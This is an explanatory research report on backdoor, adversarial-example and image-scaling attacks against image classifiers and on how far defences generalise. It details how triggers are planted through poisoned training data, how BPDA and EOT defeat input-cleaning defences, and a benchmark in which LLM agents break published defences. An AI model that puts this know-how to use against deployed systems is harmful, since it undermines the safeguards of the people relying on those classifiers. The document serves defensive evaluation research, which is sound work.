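# How far defences against backdoor and adversarial attacks on image classifiers generalise across attack types

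## What are these attacks, and what does it mean for a defence to generalise?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "cat". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets using a large collection of labelled pictures. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make such systems fail, and how to stop them.

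Three kinds of attack on image classifiers are relevant here. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, while the network is in use, so that a normally trained network misclassifies it. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network works normally until it receives an image with the trigger, a pattern or transformation the attacker chose, and then it outputs the class the attacker picked. An image-scaling attack exploits the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the network, so that the shrunken copy shows something different from the full-size image.

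*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers, according to the OECD's summary. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, and most backdoors start with poisoned training data. A scaling attack can be used for either evasion or poisoning. Most defences come out of research on just one of these attacks, and their designers usually test them against that one, although a deployed classifier may face any of them.

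### From file to label

Suppose a car's camera takes an 896 by 896 pixel picture of a stop sign, but the network that processes it accepts only 224 by 224. Such mismatches are common. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked at nine popular models in *Seeing is Not Believing* and found that every one had a fixed input size, from 32 by 32 pixels for the early digit reader LeNet-5 to 299 by 299 for Google's Inception. One of the nine, a self-driving model, took 200 by 66 images, and none of the cameras that NVIDIA recommended for its driving models produced that size.

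So a software library shrinks the picture, often without the programmer asking. In the example, each side shrinks by a factor of 4 (the scaling ratio, β), and 802,816 pixels become 50,176. The software then typically divides the brightness values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255. The network receives three colour values per pixel, computes a score for every class, and returns the class with the highest score.

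A backdoor attacker interferes with training, either by adding altered images to the training set or by training the network themselves, and later presents an image containing the trigger, such as a photograph of a stop sign that carries it. Someone making an adversarial example changes the image at test time, without interfering with training. A scaling attacker alters the full-size image, mainly the pixels that the resizing algorithm will use.

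Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the scaling attack with an image of 672 by 224 pixels that looked like a sheep. After the resizing function of Caffe, a deep-learning framework, reduced it to 224 by 224, it showed a wolf. The classifier labelled it "White Wolf", which was correct for the image it received.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes C(x) for the classifier's output on image x and y for the true label. An untargeted adversarial example x_adv satisfies C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted one satisfies C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker wants.

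To find such an image, the attacker turns training around. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker picks a change δ from a set of allowed changes. When a norm bounds that set, the problem reads:

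maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖p measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of a vector. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so one large change can add as much to it as many tiny ones.

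The way a change to an image is measured affects which altered images an attacker may use. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 colour values. Common budgets on it are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Moving every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but the change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Moving a single value by 0.4 stays within the L2 budget but is more than twelve times the L∞ budget. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a network that withstands everything in one set may still fail on the other.

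Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search. The attacker starts at a random point inside the allowed set and computes the gradient, which tells for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every value then moves a small step η in the harmful direction. If the result lies outside the budget, a projection Π puts it back at the nearest allowed point, and the procedure repeats:

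x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They granted that their search could have missed isolated points with higher loss.

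The same paper turns the attack into a defence. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low on the worst allowed version of each training image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If that inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change to the image will fool the network. This guarantee covers only allowed changes, and even for those it is weaker in practice because PGD only approximates the maximum.

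### Backdoors and their triggers

Research on backdoor attacks began with the case of outsourced training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on private validation images. A malicious trainer therefore wants the network to pass this check but misbehave whenever an image contains the trigger, a pattern the trainer has chosen. The paper's backdoored traffic-sign networks reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

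A patch trigger of this kind has a simple formula:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger replaces the picture inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker stamps the patch on some training images from other classes and relabels them all as, say, "bird". Nothing else in these images suggests a bird, so the network learns to rely on the patch.

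A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed each picture with a second one, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. The attacker can use a small α in the training images, which someone might inspect, and a larger α at test time, because a stronger trigger works more often. Against a face-recognition model trained on about 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images were enough to achieve a success rate above 80%. Later papers call this attack Blended.

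*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger and adds no content. It gives each point in a coarse grid (4 by 4 in the experiments) a small random shift, interpolates the shifts into a smooth warping field, and applies the same field to every poisoned image. Networks trained in the standard way learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore also trained on images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 94.15% on clean images and classified 99.55% of images with the chosen warp as the target class. People asked to tell altered images from clean ones got 28% of them wrong, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier triggers.

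All of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned training images carry the attacker's label. A person who looks through the data will find mislabelled images, such as a frog labelled "bird". A clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, which makes it harder to carry out. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put a patch only on images that already belonged to the target class, and the attack mostly failed. Even at a poisoning level of 25%, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. The network can learn to classify these images from their ordinary features, so it does not need the patch.

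Their remedy was to make the bird harder to recognise. One method uses a generative model to shift the image part of the way towards another class. The other adds an adversarial perturbation computed on a separately trained network. The attacker then stamps the trigger on top, preferably in all four corners so that the cropping and flipping common in training do not remove it. Because the second method uses an adversarial example to build a backdoor, the two attacks are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

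Earlier triggers were arbitrary patterns unrelated to the target class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) instead optimise the trigger until it carries features of that class, so the network readily associates the two. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, altering 0.05% of the training data caused the network to assign 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. Existing clean-label attacks achieved 1.72% with the same share of poisoned data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues argue that because the network retains the trigger's features as firmly as the real features of the class, trying to remove the trigger damages accuracy first.

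### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, arguing that a claim of security without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacks above have considerably different threat models.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When | What the attacker must know |
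|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example (PGD) | Pixel values of the test image, within a budget | Test time | The network's parameters, or a similar network to practise on |
| BadNets | The whole training process; the trigger at test time | Training and test time | The network design the user asked for |
| Blended | A few added training images and their labels; the trigger at test time | Training and test time | Nothing about the network or the other training data |
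| WaNet | The whole training process; the warp at test time | Training and test time | Everything about the network, having trained it |
| Label-Consistent | Some training images, with correct labels; the trigger at test time | Training and test time | Network design, training procedure and similar data (less in a weaker version) |
| Narcissus | A very small share of target-class images, with correct labels; the trigger at test time | Training and test time | Examples of the target class, the general task, some related public images |
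| Image scaling | The full-size image | Test time, or training time to hide poison | The resizing algorithm and the network's input size |

An image-scaling attacker doesn't need to know the network's parameters or training data. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) add in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that the attacker can easily guess the resizing set-up, because the common libraries offer few configurations, or work it out by querying the system.

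Attack names can be misleading. In Gu and colleagues' BadNets attack, the attacker controls the training process, but later papers often use "BadNets" for the patch alone. For instance, Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training images with a BadNets patch and kept the labels correct in one set of experiments, then poisoned 1% and changed the labels in another. To interpret a result "against BadNets", readers need to know which version of the attack was used.

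### Measuring attack and defence

The rest of this report uses three percentages, illustrated here with an invented example. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. A network labels 9,400 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. An attacker whose target is "bird" adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that do not show birds, and the network labels 8,550 of these as birds. The attack success rate (ASR) is 8,550 out of 9,000, or 95%. Separately, someone runs PGD on all 10,000 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the network still labels 4,600 correctly, so its robust accuracy at that budget is 46%. Mądry and colleagues reported the same robust accuracy for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

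Not every paper leaves images of the target class, here the birds, out of the ASR. Turner and colleagues exclude them, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), averages over the whole test set. A perfect network that ignored the trigger would score 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second, because it would still label the real birds as birds. Chen and colleagues also required the network to assign the target label a probability above 0.85. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little.

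A low ASR can also make a defence look better than it is. If the attacker wants a triggered frog classified as "bird" and the network calls it a truck, the attack has failed but the classifier is still wrong. A defence that badly damages the network may also lower the ASR as a side effect, so the ASR should be read alongside the clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues measured 94.68% clean accuracy and 100% ASR for their relabelled 3-by-3 patch without any defence. A useful defence has to lower the ASR without giving up much clean accuracy.

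Robust accuracy has a different weakness because it depends on how well the attack searches for image changes that cause misclassification. A weak attack misses some of these changes, which makes the network look more robust than it is. For this reason, the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. It also invites results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

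*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard holds 98 CIFAR-10 models for the L∞ budget of 8/255 and only 20 for the L2 budget of 0.5, so it provides much more evidence about defences against L∞ attacks than against L2 attacks.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

A paper that calls a defence general may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

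In the most modest sense, a defence generalises if it also works on new variants of the attack it was built for. These could be adversarial examples with a larger perturbation budget or another norm, or backdoors with a different trigger or with correct labels instead of false ones. Even this is a demanding test. Nguyen and Tran observed that designers of earlier backdoor defences had commonly assumed the trigger was a patch, which is not true of an attack that warps the image. Zeng and colleagues found that a simple detector of unusual high-frequency detail caught their original trigger but failed once they restricted the trigger to low frequencies.

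Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. The vast majority reported tests only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple visible patches, and more than 73% used CIFAR-10 or the even simpler handwritten digits of MNIST. When such a paper reports no results for other triggers, we can't tell whether its defence would work against them.

A stronger claim is that a defence against one class of attack also stops another, for example that adversarial training prevents backdoors. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the outcome depended heavily on which kind of perturbation the training used. Adversarial training might help because a network that keeps its answer when an image changes a little might also keep it when a small trigger appears. But a patch that turns a few pixels from black to white lies far outside an L∞ budget of 8/255,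 even if it covers under 1% of the image. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if networks were made robust to adversarial examples, because networks are supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them.

A wrapper is a step that hides another attack's content until the software has preprocessed the image. The main example is image scaling, and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) describes two uses for it. An attacker who trains the network can use it to hide the trigger at test time from anyone inspecting the incoming images. An attacker who can only supply training data can use it to hide the poison in the training images. The network ends up with the same backdoor, but the full-size files look clean.

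Whether a wrapper defeats a defence should depend largely on whether the defence acts before or after the image is shrunk. A person or program that examines files at full size may miss content that appears only after shrinking. Adversarial training works on the shrunken image, so a wrapped trigger or perturbation reaches it much as an unwrapped one would. Adversarial training doesn't help when the hidden content is a complete picture of something else. Quiring and colleagues point out that such a scaling attack would succeed even against a network immune to adversarial examples, because the resized image actually shows the target class.

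CIFAR-10 experiments rarely address this, because the images already match the network's input size and don't need shrinking. Quiring and Rieck had to enlarge the images to 256 by 256 pixels before they could study wrappers.

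## How are defences tested, and why did many that clean the input fail?

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean each image before passing it to the classifier. They are attractive because the designer doesn't need to know which norm the attacker uses, or even whether the image contains an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor trigger. If cleaning removed every kind of small malicious change, a single defence would work against a wide range of attacks.

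Early tests of defences that clean the input gave good results, but they mostly relied on existing attacks, which can fail against a new defence even if it isn't robust. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, follows the gradient, so a cleaning step that makes the gradient unusable will stop it even if many adversarial examples lie within the perturbation budget. An attacker who has read about the defence can find these examples with a different search method. A convincing test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed for that defence and limited only by the threat model.

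### How cleaning should work

The defended system passes an image x through a cleaner g and then a classifier f, computing f(g(x)). A good cleaner barely changes an ordinary picture, so g(x) ≈ x when x is ordinary.

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and some defences use it in the hope of discarding the adversarial perturbation too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a defence in which Guo and colleagues tried JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, rounding brightness values to fewer levels, and rebuilding a picture from only part of it or from pieces of other pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the strongest versions kept accuracy above 60% under the attacks their designers used.

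A defence by Xie and colleagues makes the input unpredictable by rescaling each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then adding a randomly placed border to reach 331 by 331. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions therefore lands in a different place on each run. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack the designers tried. The designers dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible.

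PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to find the most probable image close to its input. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

### Attacking through the cleaner

Athalye and colleagues call what these defences have in common "obfuscated gradients". A cleaner may contain a step with no useful gradient, behave randomly, or run a network so many times in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can get around each of these problems with a different method.

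A cleaner might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32, so that 108 and 109 both become 96. Because such a small change doesn't alter the output, the gradient through the cleaner is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But 113 becomes 128, so raising a pixel from 108 to 113 changes its cleaned value by 32.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) exploits this. The attacker first runs the image forward through the real cleaner and the real classifier. Going backwards, they compute the gradient through the classifier as usual, then pretend that the cleaner had returned its input unchanged:

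∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

They take a PGD step in that direction, project the result back into the budget, clean the new image and repeat. In the rounding example, the borrowed gradient keeps pushing the value up from 108 until it passes 112 and the cleaned value jumps. Individual steps are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them, but the errors tend to average out. If the cleaner changes images too much for this shortcut, the attacker can substitute another smooth function that resembles the cleaner. The substitute should replace the cleaner only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used one in both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely.

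Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker draws n of them at every step and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

The resulting perturbation works for most random sizes and borders instead of only one combination. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that switched off neurons at random. An attacker can combine EOT and BPDA when a cleaner is both random and non-differentiable.

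When a cleaner runs a long optimisation loop, the attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the cleaner would leave unchanged.

### Broken defences in 2018 and 2020

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by Guo's strongest transformations to 0%, and the classifier assigned every attacked image to the class they had chosen. Accuracy with random resizing also fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. With PixelDefend, accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

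These cleaners were among nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, including Mądry and colleagues' version, which still had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

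Combining a broken defence with adversarial training was no better than adversarial training alone. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Another defence, which re-encoded brightness values as strings of ones and zeros, was reported to reach 80% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained their network against a weak attack, which didn't make it robust to a strong one.

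Researchers responded by using adaptive tests more often. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively, and circumvented every one. Most of the thirteen added no robustness, since their accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model.

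Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined without needing new techniques. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing the attack to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result isn't a failure rate for the whole literature. But they didn't choose the defences for being easy to break, and all had passed peer review at top conferences. Their advice includes attacking the complete defence wherever possible, especially any preprocessing.

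### AutoAttack as a minimum

Designing a good attack for every defence takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard suite that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that maximises the usual cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size, starting large and halving the step when progress stalls;
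- the same algorithm with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which also uses gradients and looks for small changes that cross the boundary between classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

The second loss corrects a weakness of the first. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Someone could multiply all of a network's class scores by 1,000 and change none of its decisions, yet PGD might then find nothing. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one gap between scores by another, so any such multiplier cancels. In its basic form, with z_y as the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is:

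DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 60. Robust accuracy would be 70% against either attack alone, but 40% against both.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Because the suite is fixed, however, a new kind of defence can defeat it without being robust, as the next generation of input-cleaning defences did.

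### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a cleaner called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise:

x_noisy = √α · x_attacked + √(1 − α) · noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. Enough noise hides the perturbation, but too much also hides the features that identify the object, so the defender has to find a level in between.

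Nie and colleagues argued that DiffPure can defend against threats it has never seen because it never trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they measured 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, reached 65.24%. In a separate test with a smaller classifier, DiffPure scored 70.0% against L∞ changes, 70.9% against L2 changes with a budget of 1, and 55.0% against slight warps. A network adversarially trained on L∞ changes scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three tests.

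Nie and colleagues did test adaptively, using AutoAttack with EOT and computing gradients through the purifier. Storing every denoising step takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead shortened the denoising process enough to differentiate through it directly. Under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%. A related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

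The standard tools had not revealed this. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the BPDA result to the way the attack computes gradients, which assumes that the defence leaves the image unchanged. This works well against JPEG compression and simple filters, whose output is close to their input, but less well against a diffusion purifier, which substantially alters even a clean image.

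DiffPure shows that a defence can cover several threat models and still be weaker against one of them than a defence built for it. Lee and Kim's figure puts DiffPure well below the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat. Its claim to generality held up better, since the stronger attack still left accuracy at 79.45% for L2 changes with a budget of 0.5, only about two points lower than AutoAttack did.

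*ADBM* (2024) then lowered the L∞ figure to 45.83% with another full-gradient attack. How much further it should fall depends on what the attacker knows about the purifier's random noise. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed the noise so that the attacker faced exactly the purifier used in the test. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with EOT alone, and 23.7% with the noise fixed. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

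EOT is weak here because it finds a perturbation that works on average against many purifiers, while each test uses a single random one. Liu and Wei measured how closely EOT's perturbations matched the best ones for the purifier in use and found a correlation of only 0.17.

Their 23.7% assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, let the attacker know the distribution of a defence's randomness but not the values it would draw. Drawing fresh noise each time gives a defender some protection against a single attempt, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one favourable draw.

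Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, which undermines the usual explanation of why it works. For one common method, the average L2 distance grew from about 1.1 to 3.6. With the noise fixed, the remaining protection came from compression. The purifier mapped neighbouring images to outputs that were much closer together, so fewer of them crossed a class boundary.

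A thorough test can require a lot of computation, but a test that uses less may overstate how well a defence works. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that approximated a diffusion purifier with a smaller network left 69% accuracy at 8/255, while a more successful attack on such purifiers left about 20% and took two days on two A100 processors.

Newer purifiers adjust an image repeatedly until the diffusion model scores it as natural, instead of simply adding noise and removing it. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that they hold up better under adaptive attack than standard purifiers, which can collapse under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, broad changes instead of fine noise. The paper's own purifier combines denoising at several noise levels. It did best against L∞ attacks and was weaker against L2 attacks unless it had extra help, such as a model trained on examples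 of adversarial changes. Such help undermines the original aim of cleaning images without needing to know the attack.

Simple ways of cleaning the input still work much less well when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agents' accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the wider field and finds that there is still no defence that is scalable, provable and robust in practice across the relevant attacks.

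### Cleaning away backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger might seem easier to remove than an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker chose it during training and the network may respond only if the pattern is mostly intact. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) tried ten ways of disturbing an image and undoing the disturbance, including blurring, rotation and JPEG compression. Shrinking the image and enlarging it again reduced the attack success rate most, on average, across five backdoor attacks and 100 CIFAR-10 images.

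Their defence, Lite-BD, needs only the labels that the classifier returns. It shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in detail using what it learned from ordinary pictures. Shrinking mixes neighbouring pixels and disrupts the trigger, and the network has not learned to restore patterns that were absent from its training data. If the classifier's label changes, Lite-BD treats this as a sign that it has removed a trigger.

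If the label stays the same, Lite-BD's second stage splits the image into frequency bands, from broad shading to fine texture. It removes one band at a time and runs the classifier on each result. If removing any one of several bands changes the label, it removes the one with the highest frequency, since this usually damages the content least. If the label never changes, Lite-BD treats the image as clean and returns the original.

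Miah and Bi tested it against ten backdoor attacks, including two that keep the correct training labels. This is a broader set than most backdoor papers use, judging by Abad and colleagues' survey of 183 papers. The table gives averages over the ten attacks for the version that uses the Real-ESRGAN enlarging network. GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

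| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | Triggered images given their true label, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 88.2% | 99.9% → 7.2% | 82.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7% → 73.4% | 99.9% → 11.3% | 64.2% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% → 82.6% | 87.6% → 20.0% | 68.0% |

Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. On GTSRB, the BadNets patch still worked 54.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, SIG, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, still worked 35.6% of the time. In a separate run on 1,000 images, SIG's success rate was 95.3% with shrinking and enlarging alone, and 22.6% once the frequency stage was added. The two stages evidently stop different triggers.

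Lite-BD also did better than two cleaners based on diffusion models, ZIP and SampDetox, at removing a 6 by 6 pixel BadNets patch from CIFAR-10 images. It cut the ASR to 2.4%, whereas the other two left it at 100% and 98.8%. Miah and Bi suspect that the diffusion models rebuilt the patch along with the rest of the picture. Lite-BD needed about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

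The amount of shrinking matters in much the same way as the amount of noise in DiffPure. Miah and Bi found that stronger shrinking lowered the ASR further, but the classifier then labelled fewer triggered images correctly because shrinking also removed real content. They recommend an intermediate setting. Shrinking can also change the predicted label of a clean image, for example from cat to dog if the image is blurry. Lite-BD then wrongly counts the change as evidence of a trigger, which probably explains some of the lost clean accuracy.

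Miah and Bi assume the attacker fully controls training, but none of the ten attacks they tested was designed to defeat Lite-BD. An adaptive attacker could shrink and enlarge the poisoned images by many random factors during training, so that the network learns to recognise what is left of the trigger. This would be EOT applied to a backdoor. The attacker could also spread the trigger across several frequency bands, since Lite-BD removes only one at a time. If the label never changed, Lite-BD would return the original image with its trigger intact. The published figures don't show how well Lite-BD would work against such attacks, so they support a claim only about the ten known ones.

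### Letting AI systems run the attack

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. Language models that can read code, run experiments and revise their approach have weakened that claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. Together, the best agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the first group and 30% of the second.

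An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. It used 24 exercises and 51 original implementations, and counted a defence as broken if accuracy fell below half its clean level. The agent had to complete four stages in order. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on original code at the time, it ran the defence correctly for 31 of the 51 implementations, obtained a usable gradient for 22, carried out a single attack step for 13, and built a full iterative attack for 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, largely because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

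Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the 2025 percentages are best read as a lower bound. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, so designers could probably afford to run such an agent on every new defence before publishing it. They would learn something useful from a successful attack, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness, because the cause may be an outdated library.

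### What a claim of generality has to pass

The attacks in the final test should differ from those the designers used to choose their settings. This is hard to ensure, because even a cleaner that isn't trained on attacks has settings that can be tuned to them. Nie and colleagues found that the best noise level for DiffPure was 0.15 on their scale for warped images but 0.075 for L∞ changes. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming has to use one setting for all of them, as Nie and colleagues did in their comparison of unseen threats. Tests of a backdoor cleaner that shrinks images should likewise include kinds of trigger that weren't used to choose how far to shrink the image.

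An adaptive attacker has to try each kind of attack, and readers should be suspicious of results that break some basic expectations. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, and that attacks should succeed more often as the budget grows. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD isn't working properly.

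The test also has to cover every step between the incoming file and the label. Wesego and Rooshenas found that a purifier could look far more robust than it was when attacks didn't follow the gradient properly through its inner loop. The test should also include resizing, because filters used against scaling attacks may have no effect on a perturbation that survives shrinking.

Finally, testers should run the defence on clean images and run the classifier without the defence. In Miah and Bi's tests on traffic signs, an older cleaner called ShrinkPad had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR), at 17.3%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 8.2%. The attack mostly failed because the classifier could no longer recognise traffic signs. Lee and Kim found that adding the defence SODEF to an already fairly robust classifier lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 49.28% when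 gradients were computed properly.

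## Does training against one adversarial perturbation protect against others?

Adversarial training withstood the adaptive attacks that broke most input-cleaning defences, which makes it an obvious candidate for a general defence against adversarial examples. It trains a network only on the changes its budget allows, so its protection against an attack that allows different changes depends on how much the two sets of changes overlap and on which features the network learns to use.

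### What each budget allows

On CIFAR-10, the common budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 each allow changes that the other forbids. An L1 budget of 12 allows even more concentrated changes than the L2 budget. The table shows the extremes for each budget, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Budget | If the attacker changes every value equally | If the attacker changes as few values as possible |
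|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Each value moves by 8/255 | No value moves by more than 8/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | Each value moves by about 2.3/255 | One value moves by 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | Each value moves by about 1/255 | Twelve values move across the whole range |

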